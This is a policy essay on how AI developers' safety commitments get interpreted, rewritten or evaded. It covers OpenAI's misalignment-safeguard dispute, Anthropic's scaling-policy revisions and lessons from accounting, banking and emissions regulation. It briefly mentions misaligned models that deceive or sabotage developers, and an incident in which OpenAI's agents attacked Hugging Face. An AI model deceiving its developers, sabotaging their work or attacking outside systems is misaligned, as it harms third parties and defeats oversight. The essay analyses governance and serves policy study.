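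On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, roughly the ability to automate serious attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. For example, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated computer networks, against 53% for the previous version. OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

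Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High for cybersecurity requires several safeguards, including some against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards and had breached SB 53, which makes the framework legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

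The argument is about one row of a table in the framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI wrote that High capability requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the risk column, it wrote that a model able to bypass the company's technical controls could undermine its management of every other risk. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

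OpenAI argued that the condition on the risk, long-range autonomy, also limits when safeguards are required. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, so on this reading OpenAI owed no misalignment safeguards. In the system card, the company called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

Two other passages in the framework support opposite sides of the dispute. A second table, on less well understood risks, lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response to long-range autonomy in a model that also has a High capability. That suggests OpenAI did think of the two conditions together. But the framework also lists arguments OpenAI might make in such a report, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. That would make a lack of autonomy something for OpenAI to demonstrate in a report, rather than a reason to skip it.

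The choice of reading had practical consequences because OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, the capability on which its reading depended. It relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had confirmed the result through internal expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that these methods couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

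The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model find new results after tens of hours of work. But when the security firm Irregular gave it a set of planned, multi-stage attacks, it solved none.

OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure it. A drafter can prevent this inconsistency by stating in the text what to assume when tests are inconclusive.

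Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project made a similar point about timing. OpenAI could have openly revised the framework in January and released the model in February. Instead, it explained its interpretation of the framework on the day of the release, while the old wording was still in force.

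The critics' reading, under which OpenAI broke its promise, fits the text better, mainly because the column that sets out the safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, the company followed the promise's wording, but whether it also served its purpose depends on how autonomous the model really was. The text is somewhat ambiguous, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wrote it that way to use the ambiguity later, so calling this "creative compliance" would claim too much.

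No public ruling has settled the matter. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, experts again asked whether the company had put the same safeguards in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack.

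By then OpenAI had faced a stricter clause in its framework. If a model has "Critical" capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and begun work on a new framework.

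Pausing one run may or may not amount to halting development. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what other work on Astra continued, and whether OpenAI still treats "cannot rule out" as reaching the threshold, as it did in February. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new allegation the Midas Project made in September, that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control.

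### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company rewriting a promise. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if it reached a trigger before the required safeguards were ready. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail but leaving level 4 and above largely undefined.

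The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4, includes a record of the changes since then.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | First triggers and safeguards; commitment to pause |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Longer gaps between tests; fewer fixed testing methods; commitment to pause kept |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
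| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite; unilateral commitment to pause removed |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Threshold for automated AI research redefined twice; changes to reporting and review |

Some of the earlier changes were made shortly before the old terms would have applied. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because users defeated the safeguards than because an employee stole the weights. Even if that was right, the company relaxed the standard shortly before it had to meet it, since it put level 3 protections into effect later that month.

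Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. First, capability thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation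 RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also considered keeping the commitment on paper by defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that compliance would be easy. It wrote that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, and it openly changed the text instead. That deserves some credit, since the loose definitions would have attracted much less criticism.

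The case against the rewrite is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that moment came nearer. Two weeks before version 3.0, it had written that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Competition wasn't a surprise either, since the company says it recognised in 2023 that it might not be able to implement the later safeguards alone.

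Other people may have relied on the promise in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments across the industry tend to give way when they conflict with shipping a model.

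By the tests used here, version 3.0 was an open revision. Anthropic published the new text with its reasons. It had determined that its current model was below the threshold in question, and it did not break the old terms before changing them. Critics can accept that description and still think the public lost something important when Anthropic dropped a duty to stop that didn't depend on anyone else.

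In exchange, the public got more information. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method for defeating its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and for that method to work as well as all the outsiders in its rewards programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The roadmap may therefore produce real work, although the company sets the goals and grades its own progress.

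On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its new policy's threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, and the company based its decision on what it expected from future models. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97 by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted that the company had met the threshold by then.

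Anthropic had redefined that threshold in April and again on 8 July, when it clarified that AI tools don't meet it merely by offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. The company said the idea had been hard to define in measurable terms. It later declared the threshold met, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid that result. Still, when a figure is this close to the threshold, a small change in the definition can decide whether it is met.

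Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists plans for that stage, such as logging all critical development work and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. But on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

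Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly point out that Anthropic held back models when no rule forced it to. But the company chose the scope of this pause and can decide when it ends. The pause covers general release, so, as with a duty to test "before release", the company's staff may go on using and building on models that the public can't reach. Amodei argues for slowing development but calls a stop or pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a separate policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

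### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy both let a competitor's behaviour change what the company has committed to do. OpenAI may relax safeguards that are firm at the outset, while Anthropic has no unconditional duty to stop but takes on a duty to stop in certain situations.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the clause | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every relevant rival can make a strong case for safety |
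| What follows | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic must delay its work until it can make a strong safety case (if it leads) or match its rivals' protections |
| Evidence needed | Rigorous confirmation | Clear or strong evidence |
| Limits | No meaningful rise in overall risk; a public announcement; safeguards still better than the rival's | The duty that comes with a lead ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has one |

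Suppose OpenAI's protections score 80 out of 100, another developer's score 70 and a careless developer's score 20. OpenAI's clause might let it drop as low as 21, as long as overall risk didn't rise meaningfully. That condition gets easier to meet as the careless developer's protections get worse, because one more dangerous model adds less to the total risk when another is already available.

One of Anthropic's duties applies only if *all* the relevant rivals are safe, so the careless developer also cancels that duty. If the race is close as well, Anthropic has no clear lead, and its other duty to delay lapses too. Anthropic then promises only to make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a rival has shown to be affordable, and says it "would strongly consider pausing". Each company's promise is therefore weakest in a close race against a careless rival, when the public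 might most want it to hold.

Both companies have a serious argument for this. If a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, and the world could end up less safe. The argument is strongest for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from a careless company's model gains little from a second one.

The case for competitor clauses is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own systems. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another developer's poor safeguards would not have reduced the damage. Each company that runs a poorly controlled model adds another chance of an accident. A drafter who accepts the case could therefore limit competitor clauses to misuse by customers, and keep the duties on internal testing, monitoring and containment in force whatever rivals do.

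## Choose between precise rules and broad principles

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read one ambiguous row of a table, and more precise wording would have settled it. But precise wording also made it easier for British companies in the 1980s to design subsidiaries that didn't legally count as subsidiaries. For each duty, a drafter has to decide how much to fix in advance and how much to leave for someone to judge later.

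McBarnet found that creative compliance works particularly well under detailed rules, because advisers can use the exact wording to work out how to avoid them. That is a good reason to consider broad principles, such as the one British accounting regulators adopted in FRS 5, a standard that told companies to report the substance of their transactions. But companies can exploit vague wording too, and regulators often complain that they exploit uncertainty in the law. A principle also does little unless someone is able and willing to enforce it.

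### Count the cases and how much they differ

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and principles, which it calls "standards". A rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer before any case arises. A principle usually costs more to use, because each company has to work out what it requires, and a court or regulator then has to apply it to what the company did.

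It therefore matters how often the duty will apply. Suppose a detailed protocol for testing AI models costs a regulator $2 million more to write than a general duty to test adequately. Each time the general duty applies, the company and the regulator together spend $50,000 more on advice and argument than they would under the protocol. The protocol pays for itself after 40 cases (40 × $50,000 = $2 million).

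Five developers that each release four models a year produce 20 cases a year. Whether they reach 40 cases depends on how long the protocol lasts before someone has to rewrite it and whether one protocol suits every model.

| Situation | Cases before a rewrite | Extra cost of writing rules | Extra cost of using a principle | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One protocol, outdated after a year | 20 | $2 million | $1 million | Principle |
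| One protocol, lasts four years | 80 | $2 million | $4 million | Rule |
| Four protocols for different kinds of model, last four years | 80 | $8 million | $4 million | Principle |
| An industry with 2,000 similar cases a year, outdated after a year | 2,000 | $2 million | $100 million | Rule |

Testing for dangerous capabilities probably belongs near the first row. There are few frontier developers, and tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found when its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which was easy to write, suits many kinds of incident and won't become outdated when models improve. One law can sensibly use a principle for testing and a rule for reporting.

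Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A principle leaves much of that to be decided afterwards, when someone judges a particular case. That delay is tolerable if a company can compensate the people it harmed, but much less so if the harm is a stolen model or a disaster.

He also treats when a law gets its content and how detailed that content is as separate questions. The threshold of 10^26 operations covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones because it is simple, and a more complex rule could also take account of test results. But extra detail helps only up to a point. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that very precise rules become complicated, leave more gaps between them and start to conflict, so companies are less certain about what they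 must do.

The sums in the table leave out evasion. They count knowing what the law requires as an advantage, but a company that knows exactly where a limit lies can also use that knowledge to get around it. Research on accountants gives some idea of how people respond to precise rules and to broad principles when they have a reason to bend them.

### What accountants do with precise and vague wording

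For decades, a US accounting standard treated a lease as a purchase with borrowed money if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life. It also had other tests, including one on the size of the payments. An airline that leased an aircraft with a 20-year life for 15 years had to show the debt, but it could avoid this by leasing the aircraft for 14 years and staying within the other limits.

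In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) studied how often auditors saw and stopped this kind of behaviour. They surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings, that is, to manipulate its reported profit.

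Managers were more likely to structure a transaction around a standard if it was precise, as the airline might with its lease, and more likely to make the attempt without structuring anything if it was imprecise. Nelson and colleagues also found that auditors were less likely to demand a correction for these kinds of attempt, but more likely to demand one if they considered the amount material or the client was small.

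So managers adapted their methods to the wording, and the auditors let through more of the attempts that fit it well. When the wording was vague, managers didn't have to redesign the transaction. But the auditors all worked for the same firm and could only describe attempts they had noticed, so the study can't show which kind of standard led to more manipulation overall.

An experiment can test that more directly because the researchers control the wording. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) compared financial reporting decisions under more and less precise standards. Preparers of accounts were more inclined to report aggressively under the more precise standards, according to *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later paper on the same question. This supports McBarnet's view of detailed rules, although a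 decision in an experiment doesn't put anyone's bonus or job at risk.

Earlier experiments point to a problem that neither form solves. In *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (1995), Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson asked tax professionals whether they would recommend a position that favoured the client and required a certain level of legal support. When the required level was described in vague words, the professionals interpreted the words generously. When it was set by a stricter numerical standard, they interpreted the evidence generously instead and could still justify an aggressive position.

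The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a law replaces "dangerous capability" with "a score above 60% on a specified test". The company can no longer argue about what "dangerous" means, but it may still choose how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities, and a half-hearted attempt might produce a score of 50%. Anthropic's first-year review found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though nobody has shown that Anthropic left them out to get a lower result. A drafter who makes the threshold precise therefore also needs to control how the company produces the evidence.

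The results on precise standards carry over to AI less easily. An accountant who exploits a vague standard faces an auditor, a securities regulator and perhaps investors' lawyers, all of whom can draw on decades of practice, and that prospect may explain much of the restraint accountants show. AI developers usually interpret their own safety frameworks first, and often nobody with authority reviews the interpretation, so vague wording could restrain them less than accountants. The finding that auditors were firmer with small clients is also discouraging, since nearly every frontier developer would be a large client.

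### The UK regulator that relied on principles

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British banks, insurers and investment firms from 2001 until 2013. It put eleven broad Principles for Businesses at the start of its rulebook, though the rest ran to several thousand pages. Its first leaders reassured firms that it would not punish anyone for breaching only a principle.

The FSA later changed its mind, and a case against the American bank Citigroup shows why. Five traders in London wrote a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices, disrupting some markets for days. No specific rule prohibited this, because nobody had foreseen it. In 2005 the FSA relied on two principles, taking due care and managing risks properly, to fine Citigroup £4 million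 and make it give up its £9.96 million profit.

The FSA would have had no case under a rulebook made up only of specific rules. But after Citigroup gave up its profit, the fine left it only £4 million worse off than if it had never made the trade. If a bank expected to lose £4 million when caught and keep £9.96 million otherwise, the trade would still be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 71%. This estimate ignores legal costs and damage to the bank's reputation. Still, a principle needs a serious penalty as much as a rule does.

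The FSA's most ambitious use of a principle was Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative built on Principle 6. It set six goals for firms that dealt with ordinary consumers. For example, firms had to give suitable advice, sell products that performed as customers had been led to expect, and avoid putting unreasonable obstacles in the way of people who wanted to complain or switch provider. Firms could design their own systems, but they had to show the FSA that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from designing a product to handling complaints. They also had to send mystery shoppers to check on their own sales staff.

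Firms still looked for an easier way to comply. Some argued that customer satisfaction surveys showed that they were selling suitable products. The FSA disagreed, because customers often couldn't judge a complicated financial product and might be happy with one that was wrong for them. Black (2010) uses this disagreement in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* to show how much work it took to settle what "fairness" meant. The disagreement also shows why a regulator needs to be able to reject a company's choice of evidence.

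Then, in September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing in financial markets. A parliamentary committee found a "substantial failure of regulation". The FSA's internal review, published in 2008, found that its supervision of the bank had been quite different from what the organisation believed. Supervisors were supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, which should have alerted them to new risks, but they monitored it remotely and only occasionally.

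Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in March 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA kept its eleven principles but began calling itself "outcomes-focused" and trusted senior managers much less. It looked at how a bank made its money, rather than mainly at whether the bank had the right committees and reporting lines. It also increased its supervisory staff by 30%, and its fines rose by 53% in 2009–10.

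The FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, later tried again with its Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for those no longer sold. The Duty added a twelfth principle, requiring firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", and supported it with more detailed requirements on products, prices, customers' understanding and customer support.

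One early result concerned GAP insurance, which covers the difference between what someone paid for a car and what an ordinary insurer pays if it is written off. In February 2024 the Authority announced that insurers with about 80% of the market had agreed to suspend sales. Only 6% of premiums went on claims, while some firms paid up to 70% in commission to sellers such as car dealers. Some insurers later resumed sales on better terms.

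The case shows how precise rules and broad principles can support each other. A precise rule made insurers report their claims figures, and those figures helped the Authority argue that the insurance broke a broad duty. We can't credit the result to the Consumer Duty alone, because insurers already had a separate duty to offer fair value. The case also doesn't measure the Consumer Duty's effect on the whole market.

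### Was the fault in the principles or the supervision?

Black explains Northern Rock more convincingly than the common view that it proves principles fail, starting with the difference between the words in a rulebook and the way a regulator works. A regulator can have principles on paper and do little with them. It can also enforce detailed rules while supervising in the way people associate with principles, by discussing the purpose of a duty and judging results. British Columbia's securities regulator did this after the province passed a principles-based law but never brought it into force.

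The FSA applied Treating Customers Fairly intensively to firms that sold to the public, but did not supervise banks' soundness in the same way. Its chairman after the crisis, Lord Turner, told Parliament that politicians had pressed it to be less intrusive. London was competing with New York for banking business, which could move abroad much more easily than sales to British consumers could. Black concludes that the FSA was arguably "not principles based enough".

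This makes weak supervision the more likely cause, though principles are still partly responsible. Principles depend heavily on supervision, so a drafter can't assess a principle without asking who will apply it. In her earlier paper, Black described seven paradoxes, ways in which a principle can undermine the benefit it was meant to bring.

| Area | What a principle can do | How it can go wrong |
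|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Leave room for judgement | The regulator settles on a precise reading that companies may not know about |
| Communication | Explain a duty's purpose in plain words | Companies struggle to follow a flood of speeches and guidance |
| Compliance | Let companies find their own methods | Nervous companies play safe or copy one another |
| Enforcement | Let a regulator act on conduct nobody foresaw | Weak enforcement makes the duty meaningless, while harsh enforcement makes companies demand rules |
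| Internal management | Give compliance staff a larger role | Staff who already lacked influence can't cope |
| Ethics | Encourage people to ask what is right | People estimate the risk of getting caught instead |
| Trust | Build trust between companies and the regulator | The approach needs that trust before it can work |

Detailed rules don't necessarily avoid these problems. The ethical one, for instance, arises under both rules and principles, since a company can treat any penalty as a cost of doing business. But a principle may make it worse, because when nobody is sure what a duty requires, a manager can describe ignoring it as taking a reasonable risk of misinterpreting it.

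Copying is likely to be a problem for AI too. Consultants sold British firms similar systems for showing that they treated customers fairly, and AI developers might also settle on one style of safety document. That would make their documents easier to compare, but it would not show that the style was good. The need for trust is also a difficulty for a new AI regulator, which has to ask developers to be candid before either side knows how the other will behave.

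### A proposal to begin with principles

For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers initially require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. At the same time, it recommends that regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge and regulators become more capable, the paper recommends turning more of the principles into rules.

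The oversight they had in mind was demanding. Before deploying a new model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators would have the power to investigate developers and correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices.

They went through nine safety practices and favored specific rules where policymakers could already write them, such as rules on what information developers should report about a model. They thought methods of preventing misuse should be left open because the best techniques were likely to change.

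Their proposal rests on seven assumptions, which have held up unevenly by late 2026.

1. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly. This still holds. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026, and OpenAI couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model had reached its highest level of cyber capability.

2. Many safety practices are at an early stage. This is now only partly true. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and legislators have found duties such as publication and incident reporting specific enough to put into law. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so a legislature could hardly have prescribed one.

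3. Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. This probably holds, since they have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers. Anthropic's new internal method for attacking its own safeguards is the kind of work that a principle is supposed to encourage. Outside organisations such as METR also contribute, but they depend on developers for access.

4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest. This holds too, and the clauses that let developers do less when a competitor is careless illustrate the pressure on them. Schuett and colleagues accept that it doesn't clearly favour either form, because a company that would abuse the freedom in a principle might also game a rule.

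5. Regulators have limited expertise and information. This has improved a little. Governments test some models, and SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks. But developers still know far more about their models than any outsider, and this is especially true of models they use only internally.

6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is the most doubtful assumption. Ten months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, no public ruling has settled whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Judging whether the framework was good enough would have been harder still. By contrast, a legislator needs little technical knowledge to write a deadline or require a company to keep certain records.

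7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The largest can certainly afford to, and SB 53's main duties leave out smaller companies. But this treats uncertainty as a burden on the company, when a company that gets to interpret its own wording may benefit from it.

The first four assumptions still give good reasons not to write detailed rules for every aspect of AI safety. The fifth and sixth are more troubling, because the proposal depends on regulators who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. SB 53 lets developers write their frameworks in broad terms but doesn't require a regulator to approve them. California has therefore adopted something like the first part of the proposal without the close oversight it was meant to come with, which is uncomfortably similar to how the FSA treated banks before 2007.

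### The case for starting with rules

Someone who doubts that strong oversight will arrive in time can reasonably prefer to start with rules. US nuclear regulation began that way. According to Schuett and colleagues, the government's own experts first wrote concrete rules, and regulators later modified them in light of a more principles-based approach.

Precise rules are easier to enforce against a company that doesn't want to cooperate. In Black's example, a safety inspector and a company can argue at length about what counts as "a safe system of work", but if a rule fixes the size of the fire doors, the inspector can measure them. Rules can also help a company's own compliance staff, who find it easier to refuse a powerful manager's request when they can point to a specific prohibition.

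Rules are usually more predictable too. In the 1990s, the FSA's predecessor ordered British firms to review their past sales of personal pensions, after they had sold unsuitable ones for years. It relied on broadly worded duties to know the customer and give suitable advice. The firms had a poor record, but they could fairly complain that the regulator had said nothing for years and then applied its interpretation retroactively. An AI developer might make the same complaint if a regulator accepted three safety cases and rejected a fourth that looked much the same.

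Perhaps the best argument for rules is that they make it easier to notice when a regulator has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A captured regulator can relax a principle without changing a word, by accepting weaker evidence. The FSA's principles stayed in place while its supervision of banks went from deferential to intrusive, so the text evidently allowed both. Before the crisis, outsiders could have learned little from the rulebook about how lightly the FSA was applying it. To relax a 72-hour reporting deadline, someone has to amend the law or let late reports go unpunished, and outsiders can notice either more easily.

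This protection is limited, because a regulator can neglect rules as well. Black notes that critics have accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement despite their detailed rules. Companies can also find gaps in precise rules, as banks did when they used conduits to evade capital rules that specified how much capital different guarantees required. Rules make some kinds of weakness easier to see, but they don't strengthen a weak regulator.

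### When to use each form

A precise rule is likely to be the better choice in these conditions:

- The duty will apply many times to similar cases, or costs very little to write.
- The right answer is known and won't change much before someone can update the rule.
- An outsider can check compliance without relying on the company's judgement.
- The rule covers the cheap substitutes that the drafter has identified.

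A broad principle is likely to work better in these:

- Cases differ a lot, or change faster than anyone could rewrite the rules.
- Companies can probably find better methods than a legislature could prescribe.
- Someone outside the company can see the evidence, has the final say on what the principle means, and is willing to use that power.

The last condition matters most, because without it the company decides what its own duty means, and the other two conditions only give it more room to do so.

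Many duties need both forms. Black recommends using them in tiers, so that principles cover the gaps between rules and rules make the principles more definite. For the duty to test a model, the principle might be that a company must not deploy a model, internally or externally, until it has shown that the risk of severe harm is acceptably low. Rules could then require the company to file a safety case before deployment, record how its staff carried out each test, and assume the model has a dangerous capability if the test for it is inconclusive. The company could still develop better tests, but it couldn't choose when to produce the evidence or interpret doubt in its own favour.

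If no regulator can yet judge the safety case, the rules about filing, records and inconclusive results are still worth having. An inspector can check most of them without much expertise, and they preserve the evidence that a more capable regulator would need later. The drafter should then add firm limits wherever compliance is easy to check, such as a ban on giving an untested model access to the company's other systems, even though some will turn out to be crude.

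## Test whether an outcome-based obligation can work

When a drafter can't write a good rule and no regulator is able to apply a principle, the drafter might instead require the company to avoid the harm. If the duty covers the harm itself, the company gains nothing by changing the visible means of causing it.

A company can get around a duty to test a model "before release" by using the model internally first, or by giving it new tools after the test. Neither workaround helps if the company is held responsible for any break-in its models carry out. The drafter doesn't have to predict these workarounds, and the company can choose whichever safeguards work best.

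An outcome-based obligation needs three things to work, and a drafter can check for each before relying on one.

1. **Measurement.** Can someone measure the outcome accurately, even if the company would prefer a different result?
2. **Timing.** Will they measure it before the harm becomes irreversible?
3. **Payment.** Can the company pay for the harm it might cause?

### Engines that recognised the test

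US law set limits on vehicle emissions and let manufacturers decide how to meet them. Emissions seem well suited to this kind of obligation because inspectors can measure exhaust gases. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly checked engines under standard test conditions, so in practice manufacturers had to pass a test.

Volkswagen admitted equipping nearly half a million US diesel vehicles with software that detected when they were being tested and switched on emissions controls that didn't operate in normal driving, according to Yacobucci (2015) in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. On the road, the cars emitted pollution at more than 40 times the legal standard, and the company wasn't caught for nearly seven years, as Coglianese and Nash note in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

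Volkswagen plainly violated the Clean Air Act, which bans devices that intentionally bypass a vehicle's emissions controls, as EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* explains. But the ban didn't help until researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars outside the laboratory in 2014.

*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) traces the history of US diesel regulation and finds that makers of heavy truck engines had gamed EPA's test in much the same way in the 1990s. Their engines met the limits at the speeds and loads used in the test, but otherwise switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. The paper cites estimates that the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, compared with $14.7 billion for Volkswagen.

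A company that supplies its own test results can cheat without special software. EPA (2026) alleged in a consent decree with the truck maker Hino that the company had regularly altered its emissions test data for more than a decade, affecting about 105,000 highway engines.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that companies free to choose their method can also find ways to pass the test without serving its purpose. Their evidence comes from one industry, and they don't show that emissions limits failed overall. But their cases show that an outcome-based obligation is only as good as its test, and that a regulator has to keep looking for ways companies could get around it.

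### Banks that estimated their own risk

Sometimes the company's own estimate serves as the measurement. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Riskier loans required more capital, so a lower estimate saved the bank money. Supervisors approved the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

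*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the fact that banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks. One bank's estimate of default risk already affects how much capital it needs, while the other bank's loan is still under the old system, where the estimate doesn't affect capital. Both banks are estimating the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar on average.

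For the same firm in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. If a bank with nothing to gain put the risk at 0.40%, a bank with capital at stake would typically put it at about 0.28–0.31%. At the median level of risk, the lower estimates cut the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

The loans with the lower estimates were no safer. Losses on them were similar or higher, and so were their interest rates, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The underestimates were also larger at banks short of capital, which had more to gain from them.

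Banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates on old loans. Those estimates didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, and the problem was worst among loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They think the most natural explanation is that banks exploited their discretion, though they accept that others are possible.

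Haselmann and Vig (2015) argued in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, an earlier summary of the research, that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. The study itself is more cautious because it didn't weigh the costs against possible benefits such as more lending.

AI developers also estimate the risk of their own products, but they have less evidence to check their estimates against. A bank can eventually compare its estimate with how many borrowers repaid, while a developer that puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% may never learn whether the right figure was 0.1% or 5%.

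### AI models that recognise evaluations

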